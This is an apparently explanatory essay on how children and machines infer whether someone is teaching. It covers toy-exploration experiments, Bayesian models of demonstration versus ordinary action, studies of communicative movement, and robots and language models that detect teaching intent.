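The toy was a set of coloured plastic pipes on a board. It squeaked when someone pulled a yellow tube out of a purple one. A button hidden inside a blue tube turned on a light, a small pad played musical notes, and a pair of black tubes held mirrors that showed the child her own face reversed.

Eighty-five children aged four and five took part at a science museum. For 25 of them, the experimenter said she would show them how her toy worked, made it squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and did it again. Another 20 had the same lesson, but she stopped immediately afterward, saying she had forgotten to write something down. For 20 more, she said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, then repeated the action. The last 20 only looked at the toy with her. She invited every child to play and see if they could figure out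 how the toy worked, then left them alone with it.

| Average | Lesson | Interrupted lesson | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing time | 119 seconds | 180 seconds | 133 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Different kinds of action | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of time on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | not compared |
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

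Children who had the full lesson played for less time, tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. Bonawitz and colleagues compared the lesson group with the average of the other groups and found that all these differences were statistically significant. They also take such a result to show that the other groups were alike, which the comparison can't establish. Playing time was nearly as short after the accident as after the lesson. Shorter play doesn't explain why the lesson group tried fewer things, because they had already tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute.

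The interrupted lesson is the most useful comparison. These children had the same friendly adult, the same promise to show them how the toy worked and the same squeak, but their teacher had no chance to continue. On average, they found nearly twice as many other functions.

### Lessons meant for someone else

A good teacher chooses what to show based on what her pupil already knows. A child who overhears a lesson can therefore treat it as complete for her own purposes only if the pupil knows about as much as she does. Bonawitz and colleagues tested this with 64 other children of the same ages. One group had the lesson themselves. Two groups watched from about two metres away as the experimenter taught either another child or their own parent. A fourth group watched her play with the toy for her own pleasure, saying, "I like to make my toy squeak."

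| Average | Lesson to the child | Lesson to another child | Lesson to a parent | Adult playing for herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of action | 3.1 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Share of time on the squeaker | 52% | 60% | 37% | 36% |
| Other functions found, out of 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 1.00 |

Children who overheard a lesson for another child played almost as narrowly as children who were taught directly, but overhearing a lesson for a parent had no such effect. Total playing time did not differ significantly this time. Children may have reasoned that the teacher would leave out things a grown-up already knew or wouldn't care about. They may also have paid closer attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule out this second explanation, though they point out that children learned the squeak equally well whether the lesson was for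 a child or a parent.

### When it pays to stop looking

The children who had the lesson made the same kind of mistake as a pedagogic robot learning from a literal human. They expected a complete lesson, but the experimenter had deliberately withheld three of the toy's functions. If the teacher had been honest and thorough, their inference would have saved them a pointless search.

Suppose a one-minute search would reveal anything else the toy does, and that finding another function would give the child five minutes of fun. She should search if she thinks the chance of finding something is more than one in five. After a lesson from the teachers described above, she puts that chance at 1/11, so she should stop. If teachers leave things out more than one time in four, she should keep looking.

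Bonawitz and colleagues likewise say there is no general answer to whether the benefits of instruction outweigh its drawbacks. It depends on how much the teacher knows and how likely the child is to discover things alone. A teacher who knew all four functions and showed them all would leave the child little to find. But she couldn't show a function that nobody had discovered, and a child who explores more might find one. They suggest that a teacher who isn't sure she knows everything could let the child explore before the lesson.

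Demonstrations can help when children are unlikely to find something by themselves. Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues, in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration* (2016), gave American 2-year-olds a felt toy that beeped, buzzed, and hid a mirror and an embroidered duck. Of 18 toddlers who saw no demonstration, only two found the beep. Toddlers who had a full lesson about the beep spent 66% of their playing time on it, compared with 48% when the lesson was interrupted and 47% when the beep was set off by accident. The full-lesson group also tried fewer kinds of action than the other groups.

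These toddlers were too young for much schooling, but American parents often teach their children at home. Shneidman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 36 toddlers from Yucatec Mayan villages in Mexico, where children learn more by watching adults work, and 30 from an American city. The experimenter either taught each child about the beep or pressed the beeper while apparently absorbed in a phone call. Mayan children tried an average of 4.2 kinds of action after the lesson and 5.4 after the phone call. The American averages were 2.9 and 5.5. Overall, the lesson significantly reduced the number of kinds of action children tried, with no significant difference between the two cultures.

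Experience of being taught may still matter. Among the 17 Mayan children who had the lesson, the older ones spent 85% of their time on the beeper and the younger ones 49%, whereas age made no difference among the Americans. Mayan adults talk to children more as the children get older, so the older toddlers may have learned what to expect from a lesson. The sample is small, and Shneidman and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

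It is also unclear what a toddler concludes. She might think that the toy does only one thing, that beeping is the most fun thing it does, or that pressing the beeper is the only thing she is allowed to do. All three beliefs would narrow her play, but only the first is a false belief about how the toy works. A child who holds the third might suspect that the toy does more but not explore it, out of politeness.

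### Catching a teacher out

Older children do care whether a lesson covers everything a toy can do. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes a 2014 study led by Hyowon Gweon, who had also worked on the squeaking toy study. Children aged six and seven first played with a toy until they had discovered everything it did. One group's toy had four buttons, which worked a wind-up mechanism, some lights, a spinning globe and music. The other group's toy looked almost the same but had only the wind-up mechanism. A puppet teacher then showed a puppet pupil only the wind-up mechanism. Children who knew about the other three functions rated the teacher much less helpful than the other group did, although both groups saw the same lesson.

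In a second experiment, the teacher then introduced another toy with four functions and again showed only one. Children who knew he had left out functions of the first toy explored the new one more thoroughly than those who had seen him give a complete lesson.

This is what a Bayesian learner should do. If nine teachers in ten are thorough, a child who catches a teacher omitting something knows that he is not one of the nine. His next short lesson is therefore no evidence about whether the new toy does more, and her belief that it does stays at 1/2. She has no reason to doubt a teacher who showed the only function of a simpler toy, so after his next short lesson her belief falls to 1/11, as before.

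Younger children find it harder to notice an omission. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) showed children videos of an adult discovering everything a toy did, followed by a puppet teaching one function. Each child rated a complete teacher and an incomplete one on a scale from 0 to 20.

| Average rating | Complete teacher | Incomplete teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 6 and 7 | 15.3 | 8.3 |
| Ages 4 and 5, complete teacher first | 17.0 | 10.9 |
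| Ages 4 and 5, incomplete teacher first | 15.9 | 15.4 |

The younger children rated the incomplete teacher lower only if they had already seen a complete one. When 32 other 4-year-olds saw both teachers before choosing the better one, 23 chose the complete teacher, and the order in which they saw them made no clear difference. Gweon and Asaba suggest that young children understand omissions but don't readily think of what the teacher could have shown instead. They compare this with studies in which children under six accept "the boy ate some cookies" when he ate them all, but do better once they have heard "all" used properly.

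Since even 2-year-olds explore less after a lesson, children seem to spend several years expecting lessons to be complete but having trouble spotting one that isn't. A 4-year-old might still explore more after a poor lesson without rating the teacher lower, but these experiments did not test that. Older children can miss omissions too. In both studies, they knew everything the toy did before they judged the teacher. But a child who learns about the squeaker and then stops exploring may never find out that her teacher left anything out, and so would have no reason to trust the next lesson less.

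Judging a teacher fairly also means considering why he left something out. *Didn't know, or didn't show?* reports that preschoolers take into account both what a teacher knew and how much he omitted. *Not by number alone*, which compared adults' ratings with a Bayesian model across 15 conditions, reports that adults considered how valuable the functions were as well as how many the teacher showed. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026) finds that children also use how informative speakers are to judge how much they know.

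Some omissions are good teaching. MIT News reports that in another study by Gweon and Laura Schulz, children preferred teachers who skipped what the children already knew or could work out. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz note in *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching* that information a beginner needs may waste the time of someone who knows more. So a learner can treat an omission as evidence only if she thinks the teacher has a fair idea of what she doesn't know.

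### Teaching without ending the search

A teacher may be able to draw attention to one function of a toy without implying that there are no others. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tested this with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and a new toy that had four functions. In two groups, the experimenter demonstrated a function. She then told one group "This is how this toy can be played with!" and, with the other, broke off to do something else. In two more groups, she let the children play until they found a function themselves, then briefly took the toy away. She told one of these groups "Super! This is how this toy can be played with!" and the other just "Super." A fifth group played without any intervention.

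| Average | Kinds of action | Other functions found, out of 3 | Share of time on the first function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult demonstrated, with the remark | 4.4 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Adult demonstrated, then broke off | 6.2 | 1.34 | 29% |
| Child discovered, with the remark | 5.8 | 1.09 | 53% |
| Child discovered, "Super" only | 6.1 | 1.03 | 43% |

The first row largely repeats the 2011 result. Children who had a full lesson tried significantly fewer kinds of action and found fewer functions than children who just played. (The difference in functions found was not significant in the comparison among the table's four groups after correction for multiple tests.) Children who made the discovery themselves and heard the remark still spent more time on that function, but they did not explore significantly less than children who just played.

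Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration complement each other. The result also fits the argument from omission. An adult who approves of something the child found hasn't picked it out from everything the toy does, so the child can't infer much from the functions the adult didn't mention.

There are two reasons for caution. Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children in the discovery groups who were unwilling to explore or unable to find anything, compared with five in the demonstration groups, so the discovery groups may have contained keener explorers. And when they pooled the four groups, children who heard the remark tried fewer kinds of action than those who didn't (5.1 compared with 6.1, p = 0.021). The remark may narrow play a little even after a child's own discovery.

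Asking a question is another way to point something out. In an earlier experiment with 180 children aged four to six, a teacher who knew all about a toy either told them to push a button or asked them what it did. Both groups were equally likely to discover the button's function, but children who heard the question played for longer and found more other functions. A question suggests that the button is worth trying without implying that the teacher has nothing else to teach.

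Questions can also help children learn from stories. In *Pedagogical questions promote causal learning in preschoolers*, Daubert, Yu and colleagues (2020) read preschoolers storybooks about psychosomatic illness, with questions in place of some of the instruction. They measured memory, learning and generalisation, so their results support teaching with questions but don't show that questions keep children exploring.

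A teacher can also tell the child that the lesson is incomplete. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* argues that teachers can use language to control how closely children stick to what they are taught. It cites an experiment in which children explored a model forest full of hidden animals, which tested whether a simple clarification could undo the effect found with the squeaking toy. In the numerical example, a teacher who says "this is one of the things it does" before making the toy squeak would no longer lower the child's belief that there is more to find.

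## How people tell a demonstration from an ordinary action

People seldom announce that they are teaching, as the adults with the toys did, so a learner often has to infer both what a person wants and whether she is trying to teach. It has to infer these together because each depends on the other. Staying off a lawn is stronger evidence of what she wants if she is teaching, and what she does at the lawn is part of the evidence about whether she is teaching.

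### Two beliefs from one walk

Bayes's theorem can update both beliefs together:

P(R, teaching | d) ∝ P(d | R, teaching) × P(R) × P(teaching)

The learner does the same for "not teaching" and rescales all the results together. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues describe such an observer, who wonders both where someone thinks the cookies are and whether she is trying to show him.

Take the grass example as Milli and Dragan set it up, and suppose the learner starts at even odds on whether the grass is allowed and on whether the person is teaching. Each of the four combinations then starts at 1/4, and the learner multiplies that by the chance of what it sees:

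| | She crosses the grass | She takes the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed, teaching | 1/4 | 0 |
| Allowed, not teaching | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Off limits, teaching | 0 | 1/4 |
| Off limits, not teaching | 0 | 1/4 |
| Total | 3/8 | 5/8 |

If she crosses the grass, the learner knows that the grass is allowed, and its belief that she is teaching rises to (1/4) / (3/8) = 2/3, because a teacher is more likely to cross. If she takes the pavement, its belief that she is teaching falls to (1/4) / (5/8) = 2/5, and its belief that the grass is allowed falls to (1/8) / (5/8) = 1/5.

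A purely pedagogic learner can't explain why someone would take the pavement one day and cross the grass the next. A learner that considers both teaching and ordinary action concludes that the grass is allowed and that the person wasn't teaching.

But some behaviour will never reveal whether she is teaching. If she keeps to the pavement every day, the learner's belief that she is teaching rises from 2/5 to 4/9 to 8/17, back towards 1/2. It levels off there because the learner becomes nearly sure that the grass is off limits, and people keep off a forbidden lawn whether or not they are teaching. The learner would learn more from watching her at several lawns. If she crosses five different ones, each crossing doubles the odds that she is teaching, and the learner's belief reaches 97%.

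A cue from outside the walk can do this faster. Suppose she looks back at the learner before she sets off, and that teachers do this four times in five and other people one time in five. If she then takes the pavement, the learner's belief in teaching is 8/11 and its belief in "allowed" is 1/11. If she takes the pavement without looking back, its belief in teaching is 1/7 and its belief in "allowed" is 2/7. Eye contact might work in a similar way for an infant.

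### Movements that achieve nothing

Adults can recognise a signal without eye contact or a familiar gesture. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* that adults do this by looking for movements that no practical goal would produce. A raised thumb is a good signal partly because hands rarely take that position while doing anything useful.

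They told people about an anthropologist on a thickly wooded island. A helicopter crew can see her only as a moving dot, and when she needs supplies she signals by walking in a pattern agreed beforehand. At other times she just goes about her work. People watched seven-second videos of the dot and rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that she was communicating. Royka and colleagues scored each path as

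rarity = 1 − (shortest distance from start to finish) / (distance walked)

A straight walk scores 0. A 30-metre walk that ends 10 metres from where it began scores 2/3, and one that ends where it began scores 1. Across 23 paths, rarity correlated with the average rating at 0.80, and at 0.87 in a repeat of the study with new people.

Repetition had its own effect on the ratings. In *Movement as a message*, an earlier report of some of the same experiments, Royka, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2018) explain that they kept the total distance constant and varied how often the walker retraced her steps. Each repetition added about 1.4 points to the rating. People also rated paths that retraced themselves above loops, although both returned to their starting point and so were equally inefficient.

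To test whether people were just responding to complicated shapes, the researchers showed the same paths with lakes close on both sides, which gave the anthropologist a practical reason for every turn. The average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99, and from 4.92 to 3.06 in the repeat experiment. In the 2018 report, only the straight path's rating did not fall, and that path had no detour for the lakes to explain. Because the movement was identical with and without the lakes, this is the best evidence in the series that people reason about why someone moved.

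It is less clear whether people saw the odd paths as signals or just couldn't think of another explanation. Royka and colleagues asked another group, who had heard nothing about signalling, to explain each path and say how hard it was to explain. The correlation between rarity and difficulty was 0.10, which supports the idea that people saw the paths as signals. But in the replication the correlation was 0.38, with an interval that excludes zero, so rare paths may have been somewhat harder to explain.

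They also built a model of the judgement. It considers every place the anthropologist could be heading and adds up how well each explains her path:

P(practical | path) ∝ Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal) × P(practical)

A clumsy zigzag towards a tree still gets some support from the goal "tree", whereas walking back and forth gets almost none from any destination. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.77. It rated repetitive paths lower than people did, and paths that wandered inefficiently in one general direction higher. Royka and colleagues think this is because the model used only the whole path, while people also considered how soon it became clear that the walker wasn't going anywhere. Excluding those two kinds of path raised the correlation to 0.90, although excluding the cases a model fits worst will improve the fit of almost any model.

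Later studies used videos of a woman who stopped stirring a bowl to make a hand movement, such as wiping her hands or moving her hair. In some versions she made the movement in the wrong place, where it could achieve nothing, and in some she made it three times. Both changes raised ratings, and how weird people found the movements did not account for the increase.

Royka and colleagues also showed the videos to the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Participants compared an ordinary movement with an altered version and chose which was communicative. They chose the misplaced version in 56% to 58% of trials and the repeated version in 61% to 63%. These figures were significantly above 50%, but far below the 84% and 91% for Americans. The differences were clearer with a less direct question. When the woman made a movement that was both misplaced and repeated, Tsimane' participants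 inferred in 79% of trials that someone else was in the room. When she made an ordinary movement, they said in 68% of trials that she was alone. (The researchers excluded 26 Tsimane' participants who gave the same answer every time and kept 59.) The tendency seems to exist outside industrial societies, but its strength there is hard to judge because people in different places may have understood the task differently.

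### A mug within reach

The model of the island walker contains nothing about how people communicate. Anything that practical goals fail to explain counts as a signal. The simple rule this suggests, that a useless movement is a communicative one, is incomplete.

A woman is driving a friend somewhere with music playing when her phone rings. As she answers it, she turns an invisible knob in the air, and her friend understands that she wants the volume turned down. The gesture changes nothing in the car, but the friend understands it by recognising the useful action it resembles. *Communicating through Acting*, a 2025 study by Gong, Jiang and colleagues, uses this example to argue that seeing the practical purpose of a movement can help people see it as communication.

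An actress performed on video 30 movements, such as drinking from a mug or twisting a puzzle cube, each in three scenes. She held the object in one scene, and in another she made the movement with an empty hand while the object stood on the table within her reach. The third scene had no object. Thirty students each saw every movement once, rated how communicative the clip was from 1 to 7, and described what she was doing.

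| | Object in her hand | Object near but unused | No object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.23 | 5.29 | 3.87 |
| Students who named the right action | 98% | 85% | 42% |

The empty table got the lowest rating of the three scenes. If only uselessness mattered, it should have rated at least as high as the unused mug, since her movement achieves nothing in either scene. In each of the two scenes where her hand was empty, the movements that students recognised more often also got higher ratings.

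Joint inference can explain this, because it compares how likely the movement is from someone who is just acting with how likely it is from someone who is communicating. Suppose the actress lifts her hand to her mouth, and the viewer starts at even odds:

| | Chance if she is just acting | Chance if she is communicating | Belief that she is communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in her hand | 20% | 5% | 20% |
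| Mug near but unused | 0.2% | 5% | 96% |
| No mug | 0.2% | 0.04% | 17% |

The simple rule uses only the first column of these invented numbers, which is the same for the last two scenes. It leaves out that someone who wants to tell you about drinking has more reason to mime it when a mug is in view to help you understand.

Gong and colleagues left the students to decide what "communicative" meant. Some may have rated how clearly the clip showed what was going on, which would also explain why the empty table scored lowest. But it wouldn't explain why the unused mug scored higher than the mug in her hand, where almost everyone knew what she was doing. The results also conflict with the ones from the island less than they might seem to, because the woman's misplaced hand movements came from familiar ones like wiping her hands, so viewers may still have recognised them.

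### When the action is useful too

Someone who teaches by demonstration usually gets something done as well. Royka and colleagues acknowledge that their studies treated practical and communicative goals as alternatives, and point out that a person may hammer in a nail partly to show how to use a hammer. Similarly, the cook who washes her hands to show a beginner how also cleans them. Her movements have a practical use, like those of the actress's hand with the mug in it, so a learner that looks only for useless movements would miss the lesson.

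A person's movements may reveal that she is demonstrating an action. In 2002 Brand and two colleagues reported that mothers move differently when they show things to infants, and called this "motionese", after the special speech that adults use with babies. Research on adults has found similar changes. *Guiding Inference* (Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) cites Brand's study and a 2018 study by Trujillo and others, which recorded people with a motion-sensing camera, as evidence that people exaggerate movements to show that they mean to communicate, for instance when demonstrating how to take the lid off a pen. It also cites studies in which people take a higher or wider path than necessary so that a partner can see where they are heading, including work by McEllin and others in which people played a virtual xylophone.

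Exaggeration can therefore convey either "I am going for this one" or "watch how I do this", and a learner that notices it still has to work out which. Another supposed mark of communication is punctuality, meaning short pauses and sharp changes of speed or direction. Royka and colleagues filmed their hand movements with two actors, one who deliberately avoided these cues and one who didn't know the study's purpose. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two. People apparently don't need these cues to recognise a signal, though they may use them when present.

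A demonstration can also have no physical feature that sets it apart from an ordinary action. Suppose your boss has just told you off for slacking. You are going to the copy room and can take either a corridor that leads only there or an equally short one that also leads to the break room. You take the first so that she can tell where you are going. An observer who expects signals to look inefficient would see nothing unusual.

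*Guiding Inference* tested this with 80 people who moved around a grid to collect a particular fruit. Half of them knew that someone would later watch their moves one at a time and try to guess which fruit they were after. This group did not take significantly more steps than the others, and about 94% of all paths were as short as possible, but the group with an audience chose short paths that revealed the right fruit sooner. In the grass example, too, crossing a permitted lawn is both perfectly efficient and the clearest thing a teacher can do.

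Observers could partly tell when players were signalling. Forty-one other people watched 24 of the paths and judged whether each player had been signalling. Their average judgements correlated at 0.65 with how often players had used that path to signal. Averaging over 41 people hides a lot of individual error, though, and the experimenters had told everyone that some players were signalling. Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger leave open whether people would suspect signalling unprompted.

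In the coloured-tile task, teachers reached their goals but took informative detours. Ho and colleagues gave these paths to a simulated observer that was initially unsure which colours were safe and whether the person was trying to be informative. Its final belief in informative intent was higher for people who had been showing than for people who had only been playing. The estimated effect was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.001), compared with 0.23 for its belief in the right colours.

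A learner can find some evidence of teaching in the path alone, without eye contact or speech. But the effect is small, even though the observer had the full set of possible reward functions and a model of how people teach in that specific game.

### What the person knew and meant

A pedagogic inference depends on both identifying a signal and considering what else the person could have done. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, Bohn and Frank (2025) tested this with cartoon animals. An animal stood between two tables, one with a single toy and the other with an identical toy and a different one. It turned to the table with two toys, and people had to pick the toy it wanted. If it had wanted the toy found on both tables, it could have made this clear by turning to the table with only that toy, so it probably wanted the different one.

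People picked the different toy about 80% of the time, whether the animal looked or pointed, and whether or not it also asked for the toy by a made-up name. In a later experiment, 67% picked it in the ordinary scene, 51% when a barrier hid the single toy from the animal, and 45% when the single toy appeared only after the animal had made its request. Guessing would give 50%. In three more comparisons, 74% to 80% picked the different toy when the animal had turned on purpose, compared with 53% to 64% when it hadn't.

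In the lawn example, a learner should therefore draw the stronger conclusion from an unused lawn only if the person knew she was allowed on the grass and chose her route. The learner can infer little from someone who stays on the pavement because she has never visited the park, or who follows it while reading her phone.

### Slips, habits and play

People also move inefficiently because they make mistakes, have habits or are enjoying themselves. Repetition helps to rule out mistakes, but it can make habits harder to tell from teaching. Suppose one person in ten is teaching, and a teacher makes a certain detour on half of her walks. The other people might each make the detour by mistake on one walk in ten, or one in ten of them might always make it out of habit while the rest never do.

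| Belief that she is teaching | After one detour | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Others make the detour by mistake | 36% | 93% |
| Others make the detour out of habit | 36% | 12% |

A single detour is equally good evidence of a demonstration whether ordinary detours come from mistakes or from habit. Three in a row are very unlikely to be mistakes, but a person with a habit takes the detour every time. A learner that has only seen clumsy people will therefore mistake someone's fixed routine for a lesson.

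Adults rely partly on the setting to tell a demonstration from an ordinary action. Royka and colleagues note that people see scratching as practical even though it is repetitive. People can exploit this by scratching an eye with a middle finger as a rude gesture, then denying that it meant anything. When neither a practical goal nor communication seems plausible, people tend to conclude that the movement was its own purpose, as in dancing. If somebody is there to watch, they interpret it as a message instead. A machine would need to know at least whether the person thinks it is watching.

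### Machines that look for a message

A rule meant to detect teaching can easily detect purposeful action instead, which is weaker evidence than a sign of teaching. In an early attempt, described in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, an artificial tutor draws two balls from a bucket in which purple is the most common colour. The learner knows how common each colour is. If the tutor makes five choices in a row that would be unlikely at random, the learner concludes that it is deliberately avoiding purple and infers that purple balls don't help. But purple never achieves a goal in this game, so a tutor that was merely good at the task would avoid it too.

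More recent systems concentrate on gestures. *GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that current robot models treat tasks as following text and overlook what people do with their hands. It draws the person's hand skeleton and a line from the fingertip onto the robot's camera image, and adds a written description of the gesture. *Hierarchical Intention-Aware Expressive Motion Generation for Humanoid Robots* (2025) has a humanoid robot infer friendly, aggressive or other intentions from a person's upper-body movements and respond to them. When the person stands still, the robot stays neutral. This is sensible for greetings, but a robot that waited for a gesture would learn nothing extra from a teacher whose only signal was choosing the clearer corridor.

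Even recognising gestures has been difficult for some models. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people choosing from four options identified 99.6% of mimed actions, while the best model identified 52.3%. A fitting background, such as a basketball court behind someone miming a shot, raised that model's score to 68.6%, and a misleading one lowered it to 37.2%. People did equally well with any background. In most of the failures the researchers inspected, the model had misperceived the movement itself. All the models were small or are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to the strongest current ones, but small models can still struggle. *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) reports that a model with four billion parameters, not trained for the task,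 did no better than guessing when picking which of 16 objects a speaker's gesture referred to (6.1% correct). Adding the gesture to a transcript of the speaker's words didn't help the model.

Machines seem to detect intentions better in text, though they don't always act on them. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages whose sender wanted either recognition or an evaluation. For example, someone who shares a finished project may want recognition but get a critique of the code. A simple classifier could identify which of the two the sender wanted from the internal activity of all six language models tested, but by default three of the models didn't respond accordingly. A robot's internal activity could likewise contain good evidence that someone is teaching, while the robot goes on learning as if she weren't.

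Teaching need not be all or nothing, either. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026), which tests how language models reason about teachers' intentions, describes a teacher who maximises

U = τ × (benefit to the student) + (1 − τ) × (benefit to the teacher)

A learner could try to estimate τ for each person instead of sorting people into two kinds. This would allow for people like a salesman, who chooses his words for their effect on you but mainly for his own benefit. It may not improve a robot's inferences, since Milli and Dragan's robot learned no more about the tiles when it allowed for people who teach only part of the time.

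An observer can also conclude that no available explanation fits. In the block-building task, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out actions that make no sense for either shape, such as putting a block down far from the others. They say that a robot that saw such an action would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. This would keep it from treating some mistakes and play as lessons, but it could still be misled by a habit that happens to resemble good teaching.

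A robot may get better clues from its own behaviour than from the person's movements. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) studied people who were free to decide how and when to teach a robot, and found that they stepped in when its behaviour conflicted with their idea of the task. One said that it kept overshooting, another that it "fails to even touch the box". A robot that has just failed could therefore raise its prior for teaching. In the grass example, if that prior is t, the belief in "allowed" after a walk on the pavement is

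(1 − t) / (3 − t)

This is 0.31 when t = 0.1 and 0.09 when t = 0.8. So if a robot has just rolled across the lawn and its owner then walks pointedly along the pavement, the robot has good reason to stay off the grass. But people respond to what they think has gone wrong, and a robot that assumes it is doing well won't recognize the demonstration.
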